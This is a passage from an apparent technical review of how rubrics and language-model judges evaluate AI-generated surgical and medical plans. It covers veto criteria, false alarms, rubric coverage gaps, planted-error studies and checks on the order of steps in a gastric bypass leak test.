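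Newer models show the same pattern in a study of dietary advice. In *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines*, Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues (2026) invented 76 patients with conditions whose dietary guidelines often conflict, such as diabetes, kidney disease and gout. They tested nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in October 2026. A panel of language models graded each answer against a checklist in which safety items and the main nutritional targets counted double.

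The five commercial models covered 81% to 92% of the weighted checklist. Separately, the judges listed any advice that could harm the patient. The GPT and Claude models did best here, but 5% to 8% of their answers still had a safety-critical flag. The judges were themselves models, so some of those flags may be false alarms.

Counting safety items double doesn't change the total much. The average checklist has about 17 weighted points, so an answer that misses one critical item and gets everything else right still earns about 88% of them. A reader who sees 88% can't tell whether the answer missed two pieces of general advice or a protein limit that matters for a patient with failing kidneys.

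### Veto criteria

A learner driver in Britain can pass the driving test with up to 15 minor faults but fails for a single serious one. A rubric can work the same way if some of its items are veto criteria, so that a plan that fails any of them is rejected whatever its other scores.

*GAPS* combines points with vetoes in a test about lung cancer. It has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria, with about twelve positive and seven negative criteria per question. Its negative criteria fall into four levels:

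- S1 covers irrelevant content.
- S2 covers errors that don't change the final recommendation.
- S3 covers inferior treatment, such as a second-line drug where a first-line drug is clearly indicated.
- S4 covers dangerous advice, such as a drug that the patient must not take or a wrong dose.

The software adds up the positive points, subtracts finite penalties for errors at levels S1 to S3, and divides by the maximum. If it finds any S4 error, such as a dangerous dose, it sets the score to zero, so an otherwise perfect answer with that error scores less than a mediocre answer without one.

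The S4 results show differences that the total score could hide. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered almost no S4 criteria, even on the hardest questions. Claude Opus 4 triggered 3.3% of the S4 criteria on simple factual questions and 25% on questions where the evidence was incomplete or conflicting. That last group has only seven questions, with about 16 S4 criteria in total, so 25% means about four errors. The study tested models from 2025, not their successors.

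Three model judges decide by majority whether an answer meets each criterion, and they agreed with a consensus of five senior clinicians on 90% of the criteria. *GAPS* does not separately report agreement on S4 errors, the figure that matters most for a veto.

The apixaban plan could still avoid this veto. The negative criteria in *GAPS* describe things an answer should not contain, while an answer that leaves out an instruction normally loses only the points for a positive criterion. A plan that tells the patient to keep taking apixaban would score zero, but a plan that doesn't mention the drug would probably lose only a few points. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) treats omissions similarly. It records critical failures separately so that averaging doesn't hide them, but its safety criterion covers harmful statements and leaves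 omissions to other criteria.

A veto can cover omissions if someone decides in advance what the plan must contain. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) calls for a list of mandatory safety requirements for each case, written before anyone sees the answers. The evaluator checks each answer against the list and raises a safety-critical flag if it fails a requirement, whatever its numerical score. For the gallbladder patient, the list would include the date of the last apixaban dose. This solves the problem for a fixed set of test cases, but a system that plans for new patients needs a new list for each one.

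In *Evaluating large language model-generated oncology nutrition responses*, Ruíz Núñez (2026) argues for treating safety, clinical appropriateness, communication, transparency and robustness as separate dimensions that can't substitute for each other, with critical safety flags that act as vetoes. Cancer patients increasingly ask language models about diets, fasting and supplements, and a fluent answer can look adequate but be unsafe. The framework is conceptual, and Ruíz Núñez leaves its validation to future work.

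### Ranking is weaker than rejection

Some methods described as a "veto" only change how answers are ranked. In *ProMedical*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that HealthBench's deductions let a model trade safety for usefulness during training. Their method first compares two answers by the number of safety violations. It compares clinical quality, and then extras such as empathy, only if those numbers are equal.

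This would fix the 0.75 example, because the safe plan has no violations and would rank first. But if all ten of SURGENT's final drafts omitted the apixaban instruction, the method would still rank one of them first. It also counts violations without weighing them, so a draft with one fatal error would rank above a draft with two less dangerous ones. A planning system also needs a rule to return no plan, or call a clinician, when every draft has a violation.

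For training, Geng and colleagues turn the ranking into a penalty. A single violation subtracts at least the highest score an answer could otherwise earn, so quality elsewhere in the answer can't make up for it. The logic is the same as giving safety more than half of SURGENT's points.

Averaging can also hide a veto. *GAPS* sets the score for a dangerous answer to zero, but in a mean over all 92 questions, that lowers the result by at most 0.011. *Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) avoids this by scoring safety and effectiveness separately. Its safety checks are pass or fail, and its effectiveness score uses weighted points. A model that fails a safety check is marked as an unacceptable risk in that scenario, however effective it was. Reporting the number of vetoes next to the average would keep them visible in *GAPS*.

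### What vetoes cost

Compensation has the advantage of limiting the damage from a judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly gives a good plan zero for safety, the plan loses 0.25 points under SURGENT's scoring and may still win, whereas a veto would reject it.

False alarms are common enough to matter. Geng and colleagues asked models to detect safety violations in medical answers that licensed physicians had already assessed. About 79% of the violations GPT-5 reported were real, and it found 74% of the real ones. The corresponding figures for Gemini 3 Pro were 69% and 60%. The best result, 92% and 87%, came from a smaller model the team had trained for this task. The team works for Xunfei Healthcare and was testing its own product. It reports no results for later versions of GPT or Gemini.

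The share of vetoes that are wrong also depends on how rare unsafe plans are. In the earlier illustration, 200 of 10,000 plans were unsafe, and a rubric with 90% coverage and 87% detection caught about 157 of them. If the judge also wrongly vetoes one in twenty of the 9,800 safe plans, it rejects 490 of them, or about three for each unsafe plan it catches.

Adding more veto criteria makes this worse. If each criterion has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a good plan has an 18% chance of being rejected by a list of twenty. A developer therefore has a reason to keep the list short and to choose items that a judge can check reliably. "States the date of the last apixaban dose" is a better veto criterion than "manages bleeding risk appropriately", because two readers are more likely to agree on whether a plan meets it.

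Many medical decisions also aren't a simple choice between accepting and rejecting a treatment. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) built 500 artificial lung cancer cases, each with a proposed treatment. In 60 of them, the drug matched the tumour but a specialist needed to review the decision, for example because the patient was very frail or had already had extensive treatment. The correct label for these cases was "partially supported". The models' instructions explained this label and gave examples of when to use it.

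GPT-4o almost never used it correctly, mislabelling 98% to 100% of these cases across its four set-ups. With a detailed checklist, the model approved 31 of the 60 treatments without the necessary caution and called the other 29 unsupported. Ashrafi and colleagues ran the tests in mid-2026 but used the 2024 versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so newer models may do better.

Their overall safety score hid the problem. GPT-4o with the checklist scored 90.1 out of 100, close to the 92.4 of a rule-based program that labelled 56 of the 60 cases correctly. The formula gives credit whenever a system doesn't fully approve one of these treatments, so calling a usable drug unsupported earns the same credit as giving the correct label. If a doctor relied on that wrong label, the patient could miss a treatment that might have helped.

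The harm from a false alarm depends largely on what happens after the veto. If the system discards the plan and nobody notices, the patient may wait unnecessarily for an operation. If the system writes new drafts until one passes, a false alarm delays the plan by only a few seconds, but each new draft is another chance for the judge to miss an error. Sending vetoed plans to a clinician avoids both problems but takes the clinician's time.

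In the illustration, the clinician would receive about 650 of the 10,000 plans. Reading them at ten minutes each would take about 108 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for all 10,000. The 43 unsafe plans that the judge or the rubric missed would be among the 9,350 that nobody read.

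## What the criteria leave out

If the rubric covers 90% of unsafe plans, about 20 of the 43 unread unsafe plans broke no criterion, so even a perfect judge would have passed them. Shi and colleagues don't report a coverage rate for SURGENT, and experiments with other medical rubrics suggest that 90% is optimistic.

### Missing, broad and wrong criteria

SURGENT's safety criterion covers sterile procedures and control of bleeding and infection, which nearly every operation needs, so it suits a rubric that has to fit every patient. Apixaban is dangerous here because this patient takes it and this plan schedules surgery for Thursday. There are far too many such combinations to list. Just 200 common drugs make 19,900 possible pairs, without counting kidney function, allergies, pregnancy or the type of anaesthetic. Most combinations are harmless, but someone has to work out which are dangerous,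 and those change as new drugs arrive.

The simplest gap is a missing criterion. No criterion in SURGENT's rubric covers the drugs a patient takes at home. A plan that never mentions a patient's apixaban can still meet four of the rubric's criteria by addressing the aim of the operation, putting its steps in the right order, and being feasible and concise.

Even if stopping a blood thinner counts as "bleeding control", SURGENT's criterion for it is too broad to help. A plan needs only to include bleeding control to meet the criterion, and the gallbladder plan does so throughout, so a judge that gives it full marks has applied the wording correctly. One way to tell a coverage gap from a detection failure is to ask whether a careful surgeon, given only the plan and the criterion, would have to mark the criterion as not met.

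A criterion can also be specific but out of date, or wrong for the hospital. A rubric based on the JAMA review would give points to a plan that restarts the full dose of apixaban on Friday, a day earlier than the English trust's guideline allows, and would withhold those points from a plan that followed the guideline.

### Errors that don't change the score

The planted-error experiment by Farrow and colleagues is the best available evidence of how much medical rubrics miss. They compiled 13 types of error from published accounts of medical language models' mistakes, and clinicians helped revise the list. They used an error type on an answer only if two models both classified it as applicable. A wrong dose, for example, is only possible if the answer mentions a drug. A third model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, then inserted the error and left the rest of the answer unchanged. Software limited the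 size of the edit, and GPT-5.6 Luna checked that the error was present and could plausibly affect diagnosis or treatment. They chose the errors without regard to whether they would break a particular rubric criterion.

The table gives the share of planted errors that lowered an answer's score on HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench, another medical benchmark with rubrics for each question.

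| Planted error | HealthBench | LiveMedBench | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises waiting when the patient needs care | 73% | 36% | 10% |
| Wrong treatment | 61% | 38% | 14% |
| Treatment that is unsafe for this patient | 57% | 23% | 23% |
| Critical step left out | 34% | 17% | 10% |
| Wrong dose or timing | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| Wrong numerical threshold | 16% | 12% | 6% |
| All 13 types | 31% | 16% | 7% |

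The rubrics therefore failed to penalise about 69% of the errors on HealthBench, 84% on LiveMedBench and 93% on HealthBench Professional. The apixaban omission belongs in the fourth row, where the rubrics penalised at most a third of the errors. They penalised wrong doses even less often, although the clinicians who reviewed a sample strongly agreed that such errors could change a patient's care.

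HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, compared with eleven on HealthBench, which probably explains some of the difference. But extra criteria helped only if they concerned the fact altered by the error.

An unchanged score can also mean that the judge missed a violation, so these figures depend on both what the criteria cover and what the judge detects. Farrow and colleagues tried to separate the two by having three judges grade the same 2,039 HealthBench pairs. GPT-4.1 gave the faulty answer a lower score in 31% of pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 40% and GLM 5.2 in 41%. Even with a newer judge, about 60% of the errors did not lower the score. The three judges may miss some of the same violations, but most of the remaining errors probably broke no criterion.

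A second test supports this. The team took 380 pairs with tied scores and ran a program that splits each answer into separate claims and searches the web for evidence on each claim. The program picked out the planted error as a claim to check in 89% of pairs and found it unsupported in 88% of those, or about 78% of all pairs. Most of these errors could therefore be found, but the rubric had no criteria that covered them. The program also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and without a separate check we can't tell how many of those were real mistakes.

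The rubrics penalised 39% of errors in answers from Kimi K3, compared with 31% in answers from o3, an older model. Errors in longer answers were harder to catch, and o3's answers were nearly twice as long as Kimi K3's. Rubrics may therefore miss more errors in surgical plans, which can be long.

In the earlier illustration, coverage and detection together caught 78% of unsafe plans, and 43 in 10,000 passed. If they caught only 31%, 138 would pass. This isn't an estimate for SURGENT, because planted errors in conversational replies may be easier or harder to catch than real errors in surgical plans. But a developer who assumes 90% coverage should have to provide evidence for it.

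A broad criterion such as "the plan contains nothing dangerous" would in principle cover every unsafe plan, but the judge has to know what is dangerous. Farrow and colleagues tested this on 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers from a dataset called MedHallu. With one generic rubric for all questions, success depended heavily on which model was judging. Results varied less between judges with question-specific rubrics that listed the expected facts. Removing the fact-checking criteria from these rubrics raised the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs from about 4% to 39%.

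Judges also disagree more about broad criteria. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the same verdict on 85% of all HealthBench criteria, but on only 71% of the generic ones that many questions share. Developers therefore face a trade-off. Specific criteria miss whatever their writers didn't anticipate, while broad ones leave the judge to rely on its own medical knowledge.

### Rubrics for each case

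Writing a new rubric for each patient should close some of these gaps. In one large attempt, Shah and colleagues had 20 clinicians write 1,646 rubrics for 823 cases. The typical rubric had five criteria. Every criterion gave points for something that a note should contain, and none deducted points for a dangerous addition.

Those rubrics also measure whether a note faithfully records a consultation, not whether the doctor made the right decisions. If the doctor never asked about blood thinners and the patient's chart doesn't list any, a perfect note won't mention apixaban, even if the patient takes it. The project shows that clinicians can write many specific rubrics, but it can't show how many unsafe plans such rubrics would cover.

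The comparison with model-written rubrics has a similar limit. Shah and colleagues used each rubric to rank the same ten notes and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In the later experiments, tau was 0.42 to 0.46 between a clinician's rubric and o3's, and 0.38 to 0.43 between two clinicians' rubrics. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.42 means two rankings have about 71% of pairs of notes in the same order.

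Two rubrics can rank notes the same way even if one lacks an essential criterion. If none of the ten notes gives a stopping date for apixaban, adding a criterion that requires one lowers all ten scores by the same proportion and doesn't change their order. Agreement on rankings therefore provides the weakest evidence about errors that all the notes share.

*Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (Chen, Maiga and colleagues, 2026) compared the criteria themselves. Its system, which runs on Llama 3.3 70B, searches trusted medical websites for evidence on a question, breaks the results into single facts, and works out what the person asking needs from the answer. It then drafts a rubric, compares the draft with the facts and adds whatever is missing.

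To test the generated rubric, another model split the experts' criteria into single requirements, and a judge decided whether the rubric implied each one. The share of requirements it implied is called clinical intent alignment. For example, if an expert's criterion requires a plan to give the dates for both stopping and restarting apixaban, it contains two requirements, and a generated rubric that covers only the stopping date implies one of them.

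The system scored 50.2% on 254 English conversations from HealthBench and 31.9% on LLMEval-Med, a Chinese benchmark. GPT-4o must have scored about 41% and 29% when it wrote rubrics without searching, judging by the improvements Chen and colleagues report. Searching for evidence helped, but the rubrics still lacked half of the experts' requirements on HealthBench and two-thirds on LLMEval-Med. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o date from 2024, so newer models may do better.

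These percentages don't measure the share of unsafe plans that a generated rubric would catch. Some of the missing requirements may concern tone or completeness, and a generated rubric may include useful criteria that the experts didn't think of. The experts' lists also have gaps. Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics that failed to penalise most of the errors Farrow and colleagues studied, so a system whose rubrics matched them perfectly would miss the same errors.

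Chen and colleagues also tested whether their rubrics could distinguish a good answer from a near-copy with one clinical error. The rubrics scored 0.977 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In an experiment by Farrow and colleagues, HealthBench's rubrics scored about 0.60 on a similar measure. Much of the difference may come from how the teams made the errors. According to Farrow and colleagues, Chen's team told a model to write errors that contradict a target rubric. Such a test can show that a rubric detects errors its criteria cover, but it reveals little about what the criteria leave out.

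*RubricRAG* uses retrieval differently, giving the model rubrics from related questions as examples. This could help the gallbladder patient if the collection included a rubric for another surgical patient on a blood thinner. If the closest match were a rubric for a healthy patient having the same operation, the new rubric would probably lack the criterion too.

### Rating possible actions for harm

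A more thorough way to build a rubric is to list what a doctor might do for a patient and have specialists rate the harm of doing or omitting each action. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark this way from 100 cases in which a generalist had asked a specialist for written advice. The cases are based on real consultations at Stanford, with details altered to protect the patients. The 2026 revision, which Medscape calls "NOHARM v2", adds ten variants of each case, with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

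Eight language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, suggested good and bad actions for every case. The team merged their 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 actions, or about 42 per case. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each action from 1 to 9.

- A score of 7 to 9 means that the plan should include the action, and leaving it out is a harm of omission.
- A score of 4 to 6 means that the balance of benefit and harm is uncertain.
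- A score of 1 to 3 means that the plan should not include the action, and recommending it is a harm of commission.

Scores of 1 and 9 mark the most severe harms, and an error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. If the benchmark included the gallbladder patient, "stop apixaban before surgery" would probably be listed with a high score. A plan that never mentioned the drug would count as harmful, but it would probably lose only a few points under the *GAPS* veto.

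Wu and colleagues found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the AI system. Tools that search medical sources before answering did best. Giving no advice had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than any system's. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) report in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* that, among widely used general models, GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, at 8.9%, and Llama 4 Maverick the highest, at almost a quarter. Phull (2026), Doximity's chief medical officer, writes in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety* that Doximity's product has since beaten two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on the same test, but gives no scores.

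More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. A short generic rubric like SURGENT's is especially likely to miss an omission that affects one patient. *IatroBench* (2026) found a similar pattern on its own harm scales. Each of the six models it tested averaged at least 0.79 for harm from omissions and at most 0.61 for harm from its recommendations.

The 80% figure may be somewhat too high. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated judge was strict and often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Also, many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some doctors wouldn't expect in this kind of reply.

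The scoring method may also miss some harmful recommendations. NOHARM's measure of precision, the share of a model's recommendations that are appropriate, counts only those that match an action on the list. If a model recommends something dangerous that isn't listed, its precision doesn't fall. An action that none of the eight models suggested could easily be missing, even from a list of 42 rated actions for one patient, because the physicians reviewed the list to check that its entries were plausible.

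The team did more than most to avoid criteria that suit only one hospital. Specialists from different institutions reviewed each case, and in 61% of cases the reviews led to small changes, such as adding extra tests, acceptable alternatives or missing details. The original advice came from specialists who could read the patient's chart, so even with that access, one expert's list for one patient is often incomplete.

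This much checking is practical for a benchmark but not for routine planning. A full run on a large model costs roughly $125 to $400, according to ARISE's *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, but only because physicians have already supplied 12,747 ratings, about 127 for each original case. A surgeon with a new patient could write the plan in far less time than three physicians would need to rate 42 possible actions.

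### Adding criteria after incidents

A rubric's defenders can reply that the criteria don't have to be complete from the start. When a plan harms a patient or comes close, the developer can add a criterion, much as hospitals improve their own checklists. Every plan has to meet the new criterion from the next day, so a rubric is easier to update than a surgeon's habits.

There is some evidence that adding criteria works for known errors. Farrow and colleagues added their 13 error types to the rubric as criteria, and the judge then caught 91% of invented evidence, 86% of unnecessary urgent referrals and 62% of wrong treatments in a sample from HealthBench. But they had given the judge the exact types of error to look for. The judge also often flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended, so a developer who adds criteria after each incident will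 also add false alarms.

How quickly this approach reduces harm depends on how rare the remaining gaps are. In an invented example, a rubric has 50 gaps, each of which lets through one unsafe plan in 10,000, so 0.5% of plans are unsafe and pass. The developer notices the first incident from each gap and closes that gap completely. After 5,000 plans, the developer will have closed about 20 gaps, and 0.3% of plans will still be unsafe and pass. After 30,000 plans, two or three gaps will remain, but 47 or 48 unsafe plans will have passed.

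Real incidents are harder to learn from. Some patients bleed even when they stop their blood thinner on schedule, so a surgeon may attribute a bleed to chance and never check the plan. A criterion added after an incident may also be too narrow. For example, one that requires a 48-hour break from apixaban would still pass a plan that schedules a spinal anaesthetic too soon after the last dose, and it wouldn't apply to patients on other blood thinners.

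A growing rubric can show that specific known gaps have closed, particularly if the developer rescores the old faulty plans and the rubric now rejects them, but it can't show that no gaps remain. A long period without a new kind of incident would put an upper limit on how often the remaining gaps cause harm, provided someone was looking for incidents and the patient population hadn't changed. But new drugs, new operations and revised guidelines can open gaps in a rubric that had none the year before.

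## Checking the order of steps

SURGENT's rubric gives points for logical order, but Shi and colleagues' paper doesn't specify which steps must come first, so the judge has to use its own medical knowledge to determine the order.

The most direct evidence on whether model judges can check the order of steps comes from stomach surgery. In *SurgGoal*, another version of the gastric bypass study mentioned earlier, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave judges sequences of steps and asked whether each sequence could achieve its goal. In a gastric bypass, the surgeon staples off a small pouch at the top of the stomach and joins the small bowel to it. The join can leak, so the surgeon tests it during the operation.

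### The rules for a leak test

The surgeon passes a tube through the mouth into the pouch, clamps the bowel just below the join, then injects dye through the tube and looks for leaks. The clamp keeps the dye from draining, so the dye stretches the pouch and presses on the join. If the surgeon injects before clamping, the dye can run down the bowel and a leaking join may look dry. A plan with the steps in that order still contains every step, but the test is void, and the surgeon may wrongly believe that the join is watertight.

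Li and colleagues use four kinds of rule, which work as follows for this test:

- Required steps: the tube, the clamp, the dye and the inspection must all appear.
- Allowed steps: the surgeon may also do a few other things, such as stopping bleeding or washing the area. Any step outside the list makes the sequence invalid.
- Dependencies: the first clamping must come before the dye, and the inspection must come after it.
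- Prohibited orderings: the surgeon may stop bleeding or wash the area only once clamping has begun, and none of the four core steps may reappear after the last inspection.

The full set of rules has 50 dependencies and prohibitions for an operation with 11 phases and 45 possible steps. A sequence that breaks any one rule is invalid.

In real surgery, steps that these rules put in order can happen at the same time. In *Gastrojejunal Anastomotic Technique. Does It Matter?*, surgeons injected 100 to 150 ml of dye while blocking the bowel, and inspected the join once the pouch had visibly swollen. A written list has to put either the injection or the blocking first, and if it puts the injection first, it breaks the rule even though the test is sensible.

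### Order errors and content errors

Li and colleagues tested the judges on 191 valid sequences and 199 invalid ones. The published percentages imply that 71 of the invalid sequences had only order errors, 68 had only content errors (a missing required step or a step that didn't belong), and 60 had both.

| Judge | Valid sequences accepted | Order errors rejected | Content errors rejected | Both kinds rejected |
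|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.5% | 11.3% | 85.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.4% | 18.3% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8% | 80.3% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Hulu-Med (a medical model) | 99.0% | 8.5% | 58.8% | 75.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro rejected about 8 of the 71 sequences that had only order errors. GPT-5.2 approved a leak test in which the dye came before the clamp, on the grounds that all the required instruments were present.

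Claude 4.5 Sonnet was much better at catching order errors but also rejected 38% of the valid sequences. It did better than chance, since a judge rejecting sequences at random at that rate would have caught only 38% of the order errors. But the false alarms would make it hard to use. If 200 of 10,000 plans had order errors and the rest were valid, Claude would reject about 161 of the faulty plans and more than 3,700 valid ones. GPT-5.2 would reject only about 255 valid plans, but it would pass 163 of the 200 faulty ones.

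### What the judges had to work with

The gap between content and order comes partly from how Li and colleagues set up the test. They gave the judges descriptions of the phases and steps, and a list of the allowed steps for each phase with the required ones marked. The judges could find content errors by comparing the sequence with this list, but they had no list of order rules and had to rely on general surgical knowledge to find order errors.

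Li and colleagues also told the judges to reject a sequence for its order only if the order made the goal of the phase impossible, and to ignore debatable cases. The rules, however, also forbid some orders that leave the goal achievable. For example, washing the area before clamping breaks a rule, but the surgeon can still complete the leak test, so a judge that follows its instructions should accept the sequence. The results count such violations together with harmful ones, such as adding dye before clamping, so the judges probably missed fewer harmful errors than the percentages suggest.

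The lenient instructions can't excuse every miss. GPT-5.2 approved a leak test that couldn't detect a leak, which the judge should have rejected even under those instructions. SURGENT's judge may have less guidance, since the published rubric includes neither rules about order nor a list of required steps.

### Similarity to a recorded operation

In many earlier tests of surgical planning, researchers compared the plan with the steps of one recorded operation and treated a close match as correct, without using any rules. Three measures of the match are common. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list of steps into the other. The Jaccard index, in its usual form, divides the number of steps the lists share by the number that appear in either. Relative order accuracy is the share of pairs of steps that come in the same order in both lists.

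Two versions of the leak test show how these measures go wrong. The reference order is tube, clamp, dye, inspect, and a plan passes if its similarity is at least 0.7, the cut-off that Li and colleagues used. For edit distance, similarity is 1 minus the ratio of edits to the length of the longer list.

| Sequence | Valid under the rules? | Edit distance | Jaccard index | Relative order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
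| Tube, dye, clamp, inspect | No | 0.50, fails | 1.00, passes | 0.83, passes |
| Tube, clamp, stop bleeding, wash, dye, inspect | Yes | 0.67, fails | 0.67, fails | 1.00, passes |

The Jaccard index gets both cases wrong. Edit distance fails the good plan because the surgeon stopped some bleeding, and relative order passes the void test because only one of six pairs of steps is reversed.

The full experiment gave similar results. Edit distance accepted only 18.8% of the valid sequences, and the Jaccard index 40.3%. Relative order accuracy accepted 93.2% of the valid sequences but rejected only 11.3% of the sequences with order errors, no better than Gemini 3 Pro. A stricter cut-off wouldn't solve this for longer plans. Swapping two neighbouring steps in a ten-step plan reverses one pair out of 45, so the plan still scores 0.98 even if the swap is dangerous. *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over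 Ordered Procedural Steps* (2025) found the same pattern in five models ordering recipe steps, which often did well on relative order but struggled to put each step in its exact position.

Researchers still score plans by their similarity to a reference. In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models a clinical guideline and an invented patient, and asked them to list, in order, the decisions that lead to a recommendation. They aligned each answer with one reference path and averaged the mismatch. GPT-5.4 followed the reference path most closely, with a mismatch of 28%, but reached the correct final decision in 63% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a mismatch of 32% and reached the correct decision in 75%.

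### Newer models

The judges in the gastric bypass study date from 2025, and Li and colleagues don't report results for newer models. The closest evidence on a newer model concerns everyday tasks and tests whether models can put steps in order themselves, not whether they can judge someone else's order. In *StepBench*, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) shuffled the steps of 6,885 procedures from the how-to website wikiHow and asked models to restore the original order.

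GPT-5.6 Sol did best, recovering the exact order of 63.0% of the procedures. It succeeded on 86.8% of those with two steps, where guessing would get half right, but on only 33.1% of those with nine or more. Some of the orders marked wrong were probably fine, because many everyday steps can be done in either order. The reference procedures also weren't perfect. In a sample of 200, 81.5% were judged correct by a majority of the people who checked them.

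Rahmani and colleagues also replaced one step in each procedure with a step from a different task and asked the models to find it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no list of allowed steps to compare against, found 66.5% of the replaced steps, about the same as its success rate on order. This task differs too much from the surgical one for a strict comparison, but the result fits the suspicion that such lists gave the surgical judges a large advantage on content errors.

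When the same model wrote complete procedures, another model judged them free of critical failures 92.1% of the time. That judge accepts a different order of steps if the procedure includes all the necessary actions, so this figure doesn't show that the order was right.

### Replacing the judge with code

Li and colleagues withheld the order rules from the judge because a judge that has them only needs to apply them, so its score would no longer show whether it understands the operation. That makes sense in a study of models' knowledge, but a hospital has a different aim and no reason to withhold a rule it has already written down.

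If the rules exist, a short program can apply them. To check the clamp, it compares the positions of the first clamping step and the dye step, and it gives the same answer every time. Li and colleagues' program classified all 390 sequences correctly. This shows that a program can apply the rules without the judges' mistakes. It isn't evidence that the rules are good, because the same rules determined which sequences counted as valid.

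A language model may not apply rules reliably, even when it is given the text. Chen and colleagues gave every model the full guideline for each patient, and the three leading commercial models got 25% to 37% of the final decisions wrong. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models on formal planning problems that take 2 to 30 actions to solve. Most plans failed to reach the goal, and the most frequent fault was an action whose preconditions weren't met, such as injecting dye while the bowel is still open. The paper advises developers to block such actions with a validator, a program that checks whether each action is possible at that point.

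The case for checking order with code is therefore strong when a plan is a list of standard steps. The gastric bypass sequences were in this form, with a number for each step. SURGENT's plans are prose, so something has to recognise that "occlude the bowel distal to the anastomosis" means clamping. A language model could do that, but if it gets a step wrong, the program will check the wrong plan. The program also can't check an order that the plan doesn't state. SURGENT returns three steps, so a leak test would have to be part of one of them, and the surgeon would have to work out the order of clamp and dye.

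Someone also has to write the rules, and the two surgeons' rules cover only one operation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the work doesn't easily extend to other procedures or hospitals. Language models could help draft rules, but they seem to struggle with order there too. *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model* (2026) used them to turn guidance from NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, into executable rules. The models rarely invented content but struggled with rules that had several temporal or procedural parts. The paper concludes that expecting a completely correct result without human oversight is unrealistic.

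Even well-written rules set only a minimum standard for safety, so a valid sequence can still be slow or repetitive. The judge experiment checked one phase at a time, so it provides no evidence about order across the whole operation. Surgeons can have good reasons to change that order. For example, some divide the omentum, a fatty sheet that hangs from the stomach, before they make the pouch because this improves their view.

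### Giving the structure to the planner

Rules can also help while a model is writing the plan. Li and colleagues showed open models video clips of real gastric bypasses, told them the current step, and asked them to plan the rest of the current phase and the next one. They then repeated the task, adding a list of the steps in each phase, written descriptions of the phases and steps, or both. The table gives the share of next-phase plans that satisfied every rule.

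| Model | Current step only | With step lists | With descriptions | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 2.9% | 64.3% | 11.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 29.4% | 68.7% | 56.7% | 89.2% |
| Lingshu 32B | 40.7% | 70.5% | 52.8% | 82.1% |

The lists helped far more than the descriptions, especially for the small model, partly because any step from outside the phase makes a plan invalid and the lists include the steps that belong. They contain no explicit order rules, but the entry for the leak test happens to give its steps in the order tube, clamp, dye, inspect. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from better ordering and how much from leaving out the wrong steps.

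Even in the best result, about one plan in nine broke a rule. No model scored above 73% on finishing the current phase. These were open models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, and the study didn't test the leading commercial models as planners.

The models did worse when they had to identify the current step from the video. Lingshu 32B identified it correctly only 39.4% of the time, and its share of valid plans for finishing the phase fell from 51.1% to 31.1%. If a model wrongly identifies the bowel as already clamped, it may write a plan that starts with the dye. That plan is logically valid, because the order would be correct if the clamp were on, but it is unsound because the clamp is not on.

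### Order and timing

These order rules also don't measure the time between steps. If the gallbladder patient takes the last apixaban tablet on Wednesday evening and has surgery on Thursday morning, the steps are in the right order, but the gap is too short under all the guidance described earlier. A judge could correctly give this plan full marks for logical order. A program could catch the problem only if the plan states both times and someone has given the program the minimum number of hours for this patient.

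## Whether a model judge notices errors and omissions

In the gastric bypass test, Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught many order errors but also raised many false alarms, so its detection rate alone would have made it look like a good judge. Testing the detection premise requires measuring both how often a judge flags faulty work and how often it flags the same work without the fault.

### Paired discrimination

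Fault injection, which means planting known errors in correct work, measures both rates. Suppose a developer copies ten good plans for patients on apixaban and deletes the stopping date from each copy. Two judges then read all 20 plans, one at a time and in random order.

| Judge | Faulty copies flagged | Correct originals flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.1 |
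| B | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.6 |

Judge A catches more of the faulty plans, but it would have flagged most of them anyway. Paired discrimination corrects for this:

paired discrimination = (pairs where the judge flags only the faulty copy − pairs where it flags only the correct original) ÷ number of pairs

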